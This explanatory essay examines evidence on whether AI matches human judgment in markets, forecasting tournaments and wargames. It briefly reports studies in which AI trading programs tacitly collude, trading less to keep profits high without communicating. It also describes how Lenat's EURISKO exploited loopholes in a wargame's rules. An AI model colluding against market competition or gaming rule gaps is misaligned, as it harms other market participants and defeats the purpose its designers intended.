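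| Error in private estimates | Noise trading | Naive human's profit | AI trader's profit | Sophisticated human's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.015 | 0.0004 | 0.016 |
| 1 | 0.2 | −0.105 | 0.076 | 0.084 |
| 6 | 0.2 | 0.007 | 0.002 | 0.015 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.375 | 0.225 | 0.403 |

The sophisticated human comes first in every row. This is inevitable because such a trader can do everything the AI does with the price and also has a private estimate. Dou and colleagues prove that the same result holds when there are many sophisticated and AI traders.

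The AI trader beats the naive humans only in the second row. In that row, the price combines many fairly good estimates, so it is a better guide to the value than any one of them. But each naive trader discounts their own estimate for possible error, so the price moves only about half as far as the value. The AI learns from its profits to expect a value of about 1.7 when the price is 1, so it buys. The naive humans trade on the errors in their own estimates and lose money.

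When private estimates are very accurate, the price is already close to the value, so the AI has little to gain. When they are very poor, the price contains too little information to learn from. Heavy noise trading also makes the price a poor signal, and in this example the naive humans always beat the AI once noise trading exceeds 0.5.

The AI in the second row succeeds by judgment, because it neither trades faster nor has extra data. It draws a better conclusion from a public price than naive people do. To do this, it relies on computation stored during a long run of practice trades in a market whose rules never change.

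Crowding can remove even this profit. All the AI traders learn the same rule, so they buy together and push the price towards the value before they can gain much from the difference. In the second row's market, each AI trader would earn a quarter of what the lone AI trader earns if there were as many AI traders as humans, and less than 1% if there were ten times as many. Crowding may also have reduced the profits of earlier computerised strategies. *Computers, AI, and Return Predictability* describes how those profits fell after the early 2000s, as cheap computing drew more traders to the strategies, though the timing alone doesn't prove that crowding was the cause.

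### How far the model applies

In the model, the most sophisticated humans are fully rational, understand how everyone else trades, and know something the AI doesn't. The finding that they always win follows almost directly from these assumptions. No real trader is fully rational or understands how everyone else trades. The model shows how people could keep an advantage, but not that the best professionals have one.

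In practice, the AI may also have private information. A fund can feed its programs any data it buys, and if a program had all the information its human rivals had, the humans would lose their guaranteed lead. *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* (Dou, Goldstein and Ji, 2023) studies AI traders that have private signals. These programs earn more than competition should allow, without communicating or intending to cooperate. They trade less on their information than competing traders would, so prices adjust more slowly and everyone with information profits for longer.

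*Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (2026) summarises the two ways trading programs can earn high profits by competing weakly. They may learn that trading aggressively provokes rivals to do the same, and so hold back. This threat works only if prices are not too efficient and the gap in information is not too large. Or the programs may share a learning error that makes them all trade too cautiously, which the paper calls "artificial stupidity" and which can happen even in efficient markets. High profits earned in either way are not evidence of good judgment.

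Although Q-learning is simple, the AI traders already reach the best rule for someone who sees only the current price, so a cleverer program with the same information could not do better. In a real market, a cleverer program might learn more from past prices. *Deep Learning to Trade* (2025) tests whether more capable learners, trading ten US stocks with partly predictable returns, can infer from prices what large institutions want to buy. Language models differ even more from the traders in the model, because they can read the news and know a great deal about companies before their first trade.

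### Look-ahead bias

That knowledge makes language models hard to test. The standard way to check a trading strategy is a backtest, which replays past prices and calculates what the strategy would have earned. But the training data of a model trained in 2025 includes accounts of the crash of March 2020 and the recovery that followed. A backtest over that period can therefore suffer from look-ahead bias, the error of letting a trader use information from after the moment of decision.

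To measure how much a model can remember, Wang asked OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna how individual stocks had moved over 20-day periods in 2022, without giving it any data. It got the direction right 75% of the time, while always guessing the more common direction would have been right 53% of the time. Its ranking of the moves had a correlation of 0.69 with the real ranking. For periods after its training data ended, the correlation fell to 0.25, which was within the margin of error of zero.

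A model that remembers market history from its training data can look like a brilliant investor. Sury's *Keeping Humans in the Loop* describes the study "Profit Mirage", in which AI trading programs made extraordinary returns in backtests. When the researchers tested the programs on data from after the training period, the best ones lost at least half of their performance, and many had no measurable profit.

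Researchers have several remedies, each with a drawback. They can hide company names and dates, but *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts* (2025) points out that a model can still recall what happened from subtler cues. They can test only on events after the training cutoff, which removes the bias, but the period is then so short that luck is hard to rule out. Or they can train new models only on older text. *DatedGPT* (2026) does this with about 100 billion tokens for each cutoff date, but such models are expensive to build and weaker than the leading ones. As a further check, *AI and Exchange Rate Predictability* (2026) builds a portfolio purely from what a model remembers about past currency returns and uses it as a benchmark for the model's forecasts.

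Tests on past data can also leak future information to a program that has memorized nothing. Wang tried a simple rule that bought shares after good earnings news and bet against them after bad news. When he matched headlines to prices by date, the rule seemed to earn 0.32% a trade. But 178 of the headlines had come out after the market closed, so the rule was trading at prices set before the news came out. When he used the correct times and traded at the next morning's opening price, the rule lost 0.067% a trade.

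Choosing test days at random causes a related problem, because a program may have trained on the days just before and after them. EconoTimes' *Random Validation Days Inflated AI Trading Scores, Everesteer Tests Show* reports that scores on random days were well above those on private tests in 26 of 28 runs. Testing in date order narrowed the gap.

### AI against analysts and fund managers

Several studies have found that AI beats most human analysts or fund managers. In *From Man vs. Machine to Man + Machine* (2024), Cao, Jiang and colleagues built an AI analyst that predicted stock returns better than most human analysts did. It was strongest when the relevant information was public but voluminous. People did better when a company was in financial distress or its value lay in assets that are harder to measure, such as patents and brands. This suggests that much of the AI's lead came from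 its ability to process large amounts of information easily, and that people kept an advantage where the documents were less conclusive.

A Stanford team, deHaan, Lee and colleagues, compared US mutual fund managers from 1990 to 2020 with a program that adjusted the managers' own portfolios every quarter using only public information. The program would have beaten 93% of them. Their paper's title, *The Shadow Price of "Public" Information*, suggests the right interpretation, which is that public information was free to obtain but expensive to process, and the program processed it at almost no cost. A manager in 1990 had neither the technique nor the computers to run it cheaply, so the comparison is not between investors of the same period.

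Results for language models are mixed. ThinkAdvisor describes a benchmark from Intelligent Alpha, which runs a fund that relies on such models. Each model can use company filings, analysts' forecasts and up to ten web searches. The best score so far was 68%, which ChatGPT achieved when predicting the direction of earnings estimates for the last quarter of 2025. A forecaster who always guessed the more common direction might also score well, so the result is hard to interpret without knowing how often that direction occurred. A correct earnings forecast also earns nothing if the share price already reflects it.

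Results are less favourable to AI when a model must manage a whole portfolio. In *From Knowing to Doing* (2026), models traded shares in 300 large Chinese companies every day, seeing only prices and trading volumes, with the companies' identities hidden. Klement, in *AI cannot pick stocks*, reports that five of the ten models beat the index, and that the best returned 85.3%, compared with 36.9% for the index. But almost all of these returns came from exposure to the market and to particular investment styles. After the researchers removed these effects, the best model's alpha over the whole test was 0.2%, and every other model's was negative.

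Wang's test also gave the models news. Six small and medium-sized models traded shares in the 56 large companies once a week, through the falling market of 2022, the crash and recovery of 2020, and most of 2026. None of the 91 runs produced a statistically significant alpha. That is weak evidence on its own, because an alpha had to be about 14% a year to be detected in a single run. The average alpha across all the runs is more informative. It was −2.3% a year, with a margin of error from −4.7% to 0.1%.

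Wang tested the models' choice of stocks more directly by replacing the company in every purchase or sale with a random one from the same industry on the same day, and repeating this 1,000 times. This removes the effects of the market, the industry and the timing. A model without skill would rank at the 50th percentile of the random versions on average. These models averaged the 54th, with about as many runs near the bottom as near the top.

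The models that traded actively tended to buy shares in companies with good news, but they earned about as much when Wang removed the headlines or gave each company another company's headlines. They also timed the 2020 crash badly, holding on average 69% of their money in stocks at the peak, 14% at the bottom and only 42% at the end of June, after most of the recovery. Access to plenty of public text gave these models no visible advantage in judgment, though larger models might do better.

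### Trading at live prices

Trading contests at live prices remove look-ahead bias, because nobody has seen the next day's prices. The best-known is Alpha Arena, run by the start-up Nof1. Its founder, Jay Azhang, says it is meant to test judgment rather than knowledge. The first round, in October and November 2025, gave six language models $10,000 each to trade cryptocurrency contracts for 17 days. According to Sina's *把AI大模型放到真实金融交易市场，Alpha Arena的两季实验测试出了什么？* (2026), the models could borrow up to 20 times their stake and saw market data but no news.

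Alibaba's Qwen3-Max gained 22% and DeepSeek gained 5%, while the other four models lost between 31% and 63%. Protos' *LLM crypto trading contest finds LLMs can’t trade crypto* notes that Qwen and DeepSeek had both doubled their money on 27 October, about a week before the end. If the contest had ended that day, both would have looked like exceptional traders. Azhang also admits that language models handle long series of numbers poorly, and the models had no other data to work with.

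In the next round, in late 2025, eight models spent two weeks trading tokens that track US technology stocks, in four contests at once. Only six of the 32 results were profitable, and together the models lost about a third of the money. ForkLog's *AI Model Grok 4.2 Triumphs in Trading Tournament* quotes Azhang's announcement that Grok 4.20 made money in all four contests, with an average gain of 12%. Grok 4.20 therefore accounts for four of the six profits.

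The four contests covered the same stocks over the same two weeks, so one habit that happened to suit that period could produce a profit in all of them. If the 32 results had instead been independent, each with a 6 in 32 chance of a profit, some model would have profited in all four of its contests only about 1% of the time. Grok's result is a reason to test it for longer, because a trader with a true Sharpe ratio of 1 would typically show a *t* of only 0.2 over two weeks, by the formula above.

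Later experiments have lasted longer, but still not long enough to distinguish skill from luck. In HKU Business School's *Testing AI in the Real World*, ten models each started with $100,000 in April 2026 and traded mostly currencies for six weeks. Qwen gained 9.9% and DeepSeek lost 15.1%. DeepSeek had come second in the first Alpha Arena, though with a different version and in a different market. An annual Sharpe ratio of 1 gives a *t*-statistic of only about 0.34 after six weeks, so the ranking could easily be chance.

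ThinkAdvisor reports that Jim Moran, who writes the blog Flat Circle, tracked 11 AI trading contests. At least one model made money in every contest, but the typical model made money in only two. *LiveOption* (2026) tested models on options, contracts whose value depends on the future price of something else, and typical returns were negative in every task. *Evaluating Investment Logic in Large Language Models* (2026), which reports on a live contest with simulated money, describes models that explain financial concepts well but often fail to trade on them profitably.

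The largest record comes from a company that runs such programs for its users. *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production* (Barton, Constantakis and colleagues, 2026) covers 3,505 accounts in which one language model traded users' own money in twelve highly speculative cryptocurrencies for 21 days. Only 16.2% of the accounts made a profit, though a 2.3% fee on every trade made that difficult.

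A second group of programs began trading in June 2026, mostly with simulated money. Over four days, they made a profit on 41% of their trades, compared with 50% for a sample of human amateurs on the same exchange. That sample came from a leaderboard, so it may have favoured successful people. Over the longer period up to late July, the programs would have lost $148,000 even without fees, so fees were not their main problem.

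Barton and colleagues traced some of the losses to poor decisions about risk. The typical program borrowed to make its position five times its stake, however volatile the asset was. It was also much more likely to pick an asset ranked third on a list of recent gainers than one ranked fourth, because the screen showed only the top three. A person who invested this way would have poor judgment, even if they could read quickly.

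None of these contests included leading professional traders, so they can't show whether AI surpasses the best people. The programs also lacked many of the resources a professional would have. Moran expects that the same programs would do better inside a top hedge fund, with its research and faster trading, but the extra profit might then come from those resources. Alexander Izydorczyk, a former head of data science at the hedge fund Coatue, has found no AI trading bot with a lasting edge. He also warns that anyone who builds one will probably keep it secret, because if others copied it, the profit would disappear. The poor public results are therefore good evidence about widely available language models but much weaker evidence about what trading firms may be running in private.

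## Forecasting world events

World events have no list of legal moves and no rules that fix what each move leads to, so no program can predict them by searching a game tree. To predict whether a government will fall by June, a forecaster has to estimate the probability from incomplete evidence, which is close to what people ordinarily mean by judgment. The answer doesn't exist yet when the forecaster gives a probability, which rules out the look-ahead bias that makes trading backtests so unreliable. Metaculus (2026), which runs forecasting tournaments for people and for AI programs (bots), notes that this also protects its tests from contamination, since no model can have seen the answers in training.

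Brute force can still help, because a program can read much more than a person before it answers. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* describes a bot that took five minutes to answer a question about the common cold and cited 212 sources.

### Two ways to score a forecast

The Brier score for a yes-or-no question is

(*p* − *o*)²

where *p* is the forecast probability and *o* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower is better, and a forecaster who always answers 50% scores 0.25. In one case that Metaculus describes, professional forecasters gave Elon Musk a 78% chance of attending the 2025 Super Bowl, and bots gave him 20%. He stayed away, so the professionals' Brier score was 0.78² ≈ 0.61 and the bots' was 0.20² = 0.04.

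Forecasters get the best average Brier score, where lower is better, by stating the probability they believe. If an event has a 70% chance of happening, a forecast of *p* has an expected score of 0.7(1 − *p*)² + 0.3*p*², which is lowest when *p* is 0.7. Even then the expected score is 0.21, while a perfect score is 0. Some researchers think the best human forecasters are already close to this kind of limit.

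To compare two teams directly, Metaculus uses a head-to-head score:

100 × ln(*b*/*h*)

where *b* is the probability that the bots gave to what actually happened and *h* is the probability that the humans gave to it. A positive score favours the bots. On the Musk question it would be 100 × ln(0.80/0.22), or about +129. The logarithm punishes confident mistakes severely. A team that gave 1% to something that happened, when the other team gave it 50%, would lose 391 points.

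### Ten bots against ten professionals

Wilson (2026), in *Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is Nearly Gone*, reports on a Metaculus tournament held from January to April 2026. In all, 173 bots forecast 297 questions, such as how many vehicles Tesla would deliver in the first quarter. Ten Pro Forecasters, whom Metaculus selects for their accuracy and clear reasoning, answered 99 of these questions.

The bot team was the ten bots that did best on questions outside the 99 used to compare the teams, so a bot couldn't get onto the team by being lucky on those 99. For yes-or-no questions, each team's forecast was the median of its members' forecasts. The Pros had three days for each question and could read and discuss one another's forecasts. The bots answered during the last 90 minutes and could not see what the Pros had said.

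The table gives the bot team's average head-to-head score in each comparison so far.

| Tournament | Bots' score | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.03 | −28.63 to −11.41 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.87 to 2.37 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | about −6.6 to 6.1 |

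The last row comes from *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, published 1 December 2026). Its interval is implied by the reported p-value of 0.935.

On 93 questions in the second quarter of 2025, the bots typically gave the actual outcome about 82% as much probability as the Pros did. By spring 2026 the figure was 99%. That change is too large to be luck, though easier questions could have contributed to it, because the two teams give the outcome nearly the same probability when both are confident and right.

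The results since then do not show that the teams are equal. The Pros' spring lead of 1.25 points could easily be chance, since they would have led by at least that much about a quarter of the time if the teams had been equally good. But the interval also allows for a real lead of nearly five points for the Pros, or of more than two for the bots. Scores varied so much between questions that confirming a true lead of 1.25 points would typically take about 850 questions. To show equality, Metaculus would have to decide beforehand what gap is too small to matter, then ask enough questions for the whole interval to fit inside that margin. A margin of five points either way would just cover the spring interval but not the summer one, even though the summer score is closer to zero.

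Individual rankings favour people more clearly. In spring, nine of the ten Pros beat every bot, and two bots beat the tenth Pro. In summer, only four Pros beat every bot, and Pros took six of the top ten places. Pooling forecasts may help the bots more than the Pros because it cancels some of the bots' separate errors, while the Pros have already learned from one another's forecasts before Metaculus combines them.

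In spring the Pros did better on 64% of the questions, but when the bots won, they often won by larger margins. The bot team was ahead on numerical questions and behind on the other kinds, though the samples were small. Some of its success with numbers could have come from precision, because bots submit a whole probability distribution as data. If the answer must be a whole number, they can put all the probability on whole numbers, which is hard for people who draw a curve on a screen. Metaculus changes the format of such questions when it discovers the problem.

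### The Metaculus Cup

AI has done better in the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal contest open to everyone. Hindustan Times reports that AI programs took first, second and fifth place in the summer 2026 Cup, which ended in September, and that people came third and fourth. No program had won before. In July, forecasters on Metaculus had put the chance of a program winning at 15%.

The Cup is weak evidence because it has only about fifty questions. In Metaculus's spring tournament, the best Pro's average score had a margin of error of about 6.4 points on 99 questions. With fifty questions it would have been about 9 points, more than the gap of 6.7 between first place and twelfth. The Cup scores forecasts somewhat differently, but luck must affect its rankings at least as much, and with hundreds of entrants the winner is likely to be both good and lucky. Only four of the top ten from the spring Cup,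 two people and two bots, were also in the top ten partway through the summer Cup.

The Cup also rewards persistence, since entrants earn more points the longer their forecasts stay close to the truth. Metaculus (2026), in a review of its own studies, reports that one of its simple bots ranked 33rd among 1,130 people in the spring Cup. But it also ranked 33rd among the 54 people who had forecast more than three-quarters of the questions, so most of the people it beat had skipped at least a quarter of them. A bot can keep forecasting throughout the contest, which probably helps its ranking even if its individual forecasts are no better than a good human's.

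### ForecastBench and the market price

The strongest claim that AI has caught up with human forecasters concerns superforecasters, people whose measured records place them among the most accurate forecasters of world events. A 2015 study found that they could predict events 300 days ahead as reliably as regular forecasters could 60 days ahead. In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters on the institute's benchmark. The best system came from the company Cassi AI. If it and the superforecasters were equally accurate, a gap at least as large as the one observed would arise 41% of the time.

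Half of ForecastBench's questions come from data series, such as share prices or counts of violent events. AI matched the superforecasters on these in May. The institute thinks language models may have an advantage on these questions because they mostly require looking up data and checking how often something has happened before. The other half come from prediction markets and forecasting platforms, and often concern unusual events that call for more judgment. In July, Cassi's system ranked above the superforecasters on that half.

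The superforecasters made their predictions in July 2024, and the institute uses a statistical adjustment to compare them with AI forecasts on later questions. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that these superforecasters worked largely alone and rarely updated their forecasts, whereas superforecasters normally make and update forecasts as a team. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, but its description of the comparison is fair. The institute plans a new round with human forecasters.

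In *The Copier Line*, the pseudonymous analyst Dominus (2026) found a more basic problem with the market questions. ForecastBench shows forecasters the market's estimate, so an entrant can score well by copying it. Of 527 entries, 442 did significantly worse than the price they had been shown, and none did demonstrably better once Dominus corrected for running 527 tests. Cassi's system and the superforecasters came closest.

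ForecastBench also ran its own simple models with and without access to the market price. On its index, a forecaster who always answers 50% scores 50, and a perfect record scores 100.

| Forecaster on market questions | Index |
|---|---|
| Simple models without the price | 51.5 |
| Simple models with the price | 68.1 |
| Copying the price shown | 70.9 |
| Superforecasters | 75.6 |
| Cassi's system | 76.6 |

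Almost all the apparent skill of the simple models came from other people's forecasts, and the models would have scored better by leaving those forecasts unchanged. Cassi's system, by contrast, beat the copied price by nearly six points, but that price was ten days old, and looking up a newer one would have been worth about 1.3 of those points. The superforecasters' score is based on only 57 market questions, so the one-point gap between them and Cassi means very little.

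### How a leading bot works

Most forecasting bots are general-purpose language models inside software that takes them through a fixed routine. The details vary, but a strong bot typically works like this:

1. A model splits the question into smaller ones and writes search queries for each.
2. The software runs the queries through news and web-search services and filters out old or irrelevant results. The winner of Metaculus's spring tournament also took screenshots of the web pages that would settle the question.
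3. The model looks for base rates, meaning how often similar events have happened in the past.
4. Several models, or several runs of the same model, each write out their reasoning and give a probability. Such a group is called an ensemble.
5. The software takes the median of these probabilities, or another model compares the arguments and settles on a final figure.
6. The software corrects the result for the bot's past overconfidence or excessive caution, and often limits how close it can get to 0% or 100%.

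The correction usually replaces *p* with a new probability *p*′ such that

ln(*p*′/(1 − *p*′)) = *a* ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)) + *b*

where the developer chooses *a* and *b* to fit past results. If *a* is 1.5 and *b* is 0, a forecast of 70% becomes 78%. This improved the Brier scores of Metaculus's bots by 0.016 on yes-or-no questions. The limit matters because of the logarithmic scoring. Raising a forecast from 99% to 99.9% gains 0.9 points if the event happens, but costs 230 if it doesn't.

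Combining forecasts helps, but adding more bots can eventually make the result worse. In the spring tournament, the best bot scored −4.51 against the Pro team, while teams of two to ten bots scored around −2. Larger teams did worse, and in summer a team of all 274 bots scored −12.08. A team needs bots that are individually good and make different mistakes.

Good bots tend to use more computation. In a survey of developers from autumn 2025, prize winners' bots made about 28 calls to a language model per question and the other bots made 7. Of the top 15 winners, 40% had their bots calculate base rates rigorously, compared with 7% of winners in the bottom half. Better developers may be more likely to do these things, so the survey can't show how much each one helps. Jeffrey Liang, who built the bot that won the summer Cup, estimates that he spent less than 150 hours and a couple of thousand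 dollars on it, so a large budget isn't essential.

### Better research or better judgment

The forecaster Robert de Neufville argues in Telling the Future (2026) that AI's judgment is generally still worse than people's, because language models lack the sense of how things tend to go that people get from experience. He thinks AI has nearly caught up with the best forecasters anyway, because judgment matters less than he used to believe. People often use it as a shortcut when a proper analysis would take too long. An AI can do the analysis, and he estimates that it does a week of his research in half an hour. For one Cup question, a bot from Preseen, a company he works with, read Ethiopian election results in Amharic. For another, it monitored Vatican newsletters for the Pope's travel plans.

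If he is right, the bots owe their results mainly to brute force. On ForecastBench, AI caught up first on questions about data series and later on one-off events, which fits this view. So does the fact that the simple models, when they were given a good market price, produced forecasts worse than the price itself. Metaculus also cites a live test in which one bot's Brier score was 3.6 times as high without web search. This shows that a bot needs facts, but not that its advantage over people comes from having more of them, since a person cut off from the news would also forecast badly.

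Some cases that Metaculus has published point the other way. On the Musk question, the Pros gave too much weight to his attendance at the two previous Super Bowls and his association with Donald Trump. The bots gave more weight to the absence of any report that he planned to go. In another case, the Pros expected Chinese youth unemployment to follow its usual seasonal decline, while the bots correctly thought that a sudden rise might last. But these are selected examples, and people deserve some of the credit for the bots' success on the Musk question, because the standard prompt for Metaculus's own bots reminds them that good forecasters favour the status quo.

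A direct test would give people and bots the same dossier on events after the model's training ended, and would bar them from looking up anything else. The dossier would be short enough for everyone to read with time to spare. The same groups would then answer similar questions with unlimited research. Suppose the bots trailed by five points with only the dossier and led by five with unlimited research. Research would then have improved the bots' results by ten points more than people's, and people would have the better judgment. The test would be imperfect because whoever compiles the dossier has already judged what is relevant, and a language model brings far more background knowledge to it than a person does.

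Neither Metaculus's team comparisons nor ForecastBench equalized research in this way. In *The Hype and the Evidence about AI Forecasting*, Good Judgment calls for a contest in which both sides answer the same questions at the same time with the same information, and complains that the leading AI companies have not accepted its invitation. The Pros are also not a purely human benchmark, because forecasters at this level already use AI for research.

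Comparisons between bots come closer to the dossier test. In the spring tournament, Metaculus gave two versions of GPT-5.1 the same prompt and the same news service. The version that reasoned longer averaged 11.3 points against the other bots, and the standard version averaged 4.6. The longer-reasoning version scored higher in all eight such pairs. In another experiment, Metaculus ran eleven bots on the same older model, DeepSeek-R1, and varied how they searched. Their scores were too close, and the margins of error too wide, to rank them with any confidence. Even the bot that did no research was not clearly worse than the one with the usual news service. The autumn survey, however, found that bots with more research sources tended to score higher.

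The GPT-5.1 result is evidence that the amount a model reads doesn't explain everything, because what the model does with the material clearly matters too. It is ambiguous evidence of judgment, though, because longer reasoning also uses more computation when the model makes its forecast.

A quite different kind of forecasting gives some support to De Neufville's claim that AI has worse judgment. *Fantasy football's AI managers close the gap* (2026) describes a Reuters analysis of chatbots that pick teams of real footballers and score points for how the players perform. After eight weeks the chatbots averaged 499 points, about the same as the average person but 75 fewer than the top 1,000. They were as disciplined as the best managers about transfers, but worse at choosing a captain, whose points count double. Only seven chatbot teams took part, and they were not specialised forecasting systems.

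Unfamiliar kinds of question may test judgment better than familiar ones. According to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, the Forecasting Research Institute found in an earlier test that AI did significantly worse on conditional questions, such as how an election result would affect the chance of a stock market crash. The institute's experts think AI has improved since then but remains behind the best superforecasters. They are also testing forecasts about Freeciv, a computer strategy game, because researchers can reload a saved game, change one decision and see what difference it makes. Real events can't be rerun this way, so a forecaster's claims about cause and effect are normally very hard to check.

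### Profits on prediction markets

On prediction markets such as Kalshi, people bet on events by trading contracts whose prices reflect the events' estimated probability. One of Preseen's developers turned $35 into $1.94 million on Kalshi in seven months, which Hindustan Times calls the sixth-best return in the site's history. FutureSearch, another company that sells AI forecasts, gained 6% in about three months on a $100,000 portfolio and claims to be beating the stock market as well. Both companies benefit from publicizing gains, and companies whose bots lose money have little reason to report it.

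Luck could explain even the most spectacular of these results. If prices are fair, any betting strategy has at most about a 1 in 55,000 chance of turning $35 into $1.94 million, so if a million people tried, up to about 18 could be expected to succeed. Preseen's good results in tournaments make skill more plausible than it would be for an unknown gambler.

Even if the profit comes from skill, automation probably accounts for much of its size. Astral Codex Ten explains that a person might need several hours to find a mispriced market and several more to work out what to bet, and can then stake only a few thousand dollars before the price corrects. A bot can do this in hundreds of markets a week. The developer said he could not multiply his money by the same factor again, because his AI had already taken the easiest profits on Kalshi and similar programs were starting to compete for the rest.

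A person who forecast as well as the bot would therefore have earned far less. The bot also profited by beating whoever set the prices in neglected markets, and those people may not have been good forecasters. To measure the bot's accuracy separately from its speed, its developer could publish its probability for every bet alongside the market price at that moment. Anyone could then compare the bot's Brier score with the market's. Brier scores are averages, so placing more bets doesn't in itself improve them.

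## Wargames and crisis simulations

Researchers usually have to measure the quality of a wargame decision within the game, whereas they can score a forecast once the outcome is known.

In some wargames, fixed rules determine the result of every action and who wins. A program that beats strong players at such a game is better at that game, just as in chess. In other wargames, players describe what they want to do and referees decide what happens. Refereed games can deal with diplomacy, surprise and public opinion, which are hard to reduce to rules, but there is no agreed way to measure whether a player is better than the experts. Two referees might give the same plan different results. The referees are usually experts themselves, so they may also mark down a plan that is better than anything they would have thought of, as an expert referee might well have done with AlphaGo's Move 37.

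Researchers who study language models often avoid the need for referees by having the models pick from a list of actions and comparing their choices with people's. This measures agreement with people, not success. Other researchers assess whether a model's reasoning is plausible. Neither approach can show that a model has better judgment than an expert, because experts can be wrong and plausible reasoning can support a bad plan.

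### EURISKO and the Traveller tournament

In July 1981, a computer program helped secure an early win over people in a wargame with fixed rules. Douglas Lenat, a computer scientist at Stanford University, entered a national tournament for the science-fiction game Traveller with a fleet that his program EURISKO had helped design. Each player had a trillion imaginary credits to spend on warships. In his 1983 paper *EURISKO*, Lenat explains that most battles were tactically trivial, so the contest came down to fleet design. EURISKO's fleet won all six knockout rounds, and a new fleet won the 1982 tournament. A fleet with an even chance in every round would win both tournaments about once in 4,000 tries, so luck is an unlikely explanation.

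A designer had to settle about 50 features of each ship, such as its armour, engines and weapons, and most features had around ten possible values. That makes roughly 10^50 designs for a single ship, far too many to try. EURISKO searched like this:

1. It started from a reasonable fleet that Lenat had supplied.
2. It changed something at random, such as the number of ships or their weapons, and discarded any fleet that broke the rules.
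3. It simulated a battle between two fleets, which took between two and 30 minutes.
4. It looked for differences between the winner and the loser, and wrote several possible design rules that would each have favoured the winner.
5. It checked these rules against earlier battles. If more than one survived, it designed new fleets that each followed one rule and broke the others, and had them fight.
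6. It used the rules that survived to decide which changes to try next.

Energy guns, for example, began with a worth of 500 out of 1,000. After many battles, EURISKO learned that a ship could carry enough armour to make these guns useless, and their worth fell to 100.

The program also started with general rules of thumb. In a companion paper, Lenat describes one that recommends studying extreme cases of anything interesting. This rule led EURISKO to try ships with extreme amounts of agility, armour and so on. The program derived a more useful lesson from the results, that the best choice was usually almost, but not quite, extreme.

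Most other players brought about 20 large, lightly armoured ships, each with one enormous gun. The game's designers had run their own computer model and concluded that a fleet of about 20 huge ships was best. EURISKO's fleet had 96 ships, most of them slow and heavily armoured, with many small weapons. In a typical battle, EURISKO lost 15 ships in the first exchange of fire and its opponent lost five, leaving EURISKO with 81 ships and the opponent with 15. After four exchanges, EURISKO had 46 ships and the opponent had one.

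### A strategy or a gap in the rules

EURISKO's findings included a strategy in the ordinary sense, which was to buy many sturdy ships instead of a few powerful ones. Human players could find it too, since the fleet that came second in 1981 was similar, though less extreme.

EURISKO also found gaps in the rules. When a hit killed members of a crew, the rules cut the crew to the next lower power of ten, for example from 370 to 100. EURISKO designed ships that needed 99 people and gave them 101, so the first hit of this kind made no difference. Its fleet also included a tiny ship so agile that ordinary weapons could not hit it. If a battle went badly, this ship could hold the line alone while the others withdrew for repairs, and then the battle could start again. Lenat explained this to his opponent in the final, who did a few calculations and surrendered without fighting.

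Lenat concluded that the program had found "unrealistic loopholes" in the game and little that would apply to real naval design. This didn't bother him, because he had set out to win the tournament. He thought EURISKO's lack of common sense had helped, since most human players designed fleets that would be sensible in real life. But the loopholes matter to anyone who wants to learn about war from a wargame, because a program designed only to win will exploit any errors in the rules and may beat a real expert by doing so.

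The organisers changed the rules for 1982 to close these gaps. *Eurisko, the Computer with a Mind of its Own* (Johnson, 1984) quotes Lenat as saying that the organisers announced the final rules only a week or so before the tournament. EURISKO's new fleet was nearly the reverse of the old one, with very fast ships and no armour. Many of the specific design rules from 1981 were now useless, but most of the general ones still worked, including the preference for nearly extreme choices. This is some evidence of transfer, though only to a new version of the same game. According to Lenat, the organisers then said they would end the tournaments if he entered and won a third time.

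EURISKO's advantage came partly from quantity. According to Johnson, the program simulated about 10,000 battles before the first tournament. Those battles covered only a minute fraction of the possible fleets, so the program was selective about what it tried. But most tournament battles took people two to four hours. Even at two hours each, 10,000 battles would fill nearly seven years of eight-hour days, which is more practice than any human entrant could have had.

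Lenat also did much of the work. He typed in 146 concepts that described the game, and each morning he reviewed the night's results, deleted design rules he thought were wrong and rewarded those he liked. He gave himself 60% of the credit and EURISKO 40%, although he wrote that the program had come up with all the innovative designs. *Replicating Douglas Lenat's Traveller TCS win*, a discussion on the website LessWrong, includes the more sceptical view that Lenat won the tournament and used EURISKO for simulations that would have been tedious by hand. Outsiders have had little chance to settle this because the program's code did not come out until Lenat's death in 2023, according to Alex_Altair, Swimmer963 and cubefox on the same site. Other people saw the victories, but the account of how the program reached its designs comes almost entirely from Lenat.

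### Experts and language models in a crisis near Taiwan

A language model can read the same briefing as a human player, so nobody has to type in the game's concepts. *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) used this to compare three OpenAI models with 214 national security experts, who played in 48 teams.

In their game, a US aircraft carrier and its escorts face many small vessels from China's maritime militia near the Taiwan Strait. Each team advises the US president, whose priorities are, in order, to protect American lives, limit damage to the ships and avoid escalation. In the first move, the team recommends when to open fire and how to use a new AI weapon. The president then uses the weapon regardless of the team's advice. It misfires and causes casualties among the militia, and the team has to plan a response to China's reaction.

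The teams had 21 possible actions over the two moves. Lamparth and colleagues designed the game so that no action is best, so their results measure agreement with experts, not success. They also told the models to simulate a team of human players accurately rather than find the best response. A model with excellent strategic judgment could therefore do badly by failing to reproduce people's mistakes.

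For 16 of the 21 actions, the difference between how often GPT-3.5 and the experts chose them was not statistically significant. The same was true of ten actions for GPT-4 and nine for GPT-4o. GPT-3.5 was the least capable of the three models, so agreement with experts did not rise with general ability. However, 48 human teams are too few to rule out some fairly large differences.

The models were more cautious than the experts in some ways and less cautious in others. In the first move, all three models were more inclined than the experts to hold fire unless fired on, but GPT-4 and GPT-4o were also more willing to let the AI weapon choose targets. Human teams that had taken de-escalatory actions in the first move took aggressive ones in the second 65% of the time, compared with 73% for GPT-4, 85% for GPT-3.5 and 86% for GPT-4o.

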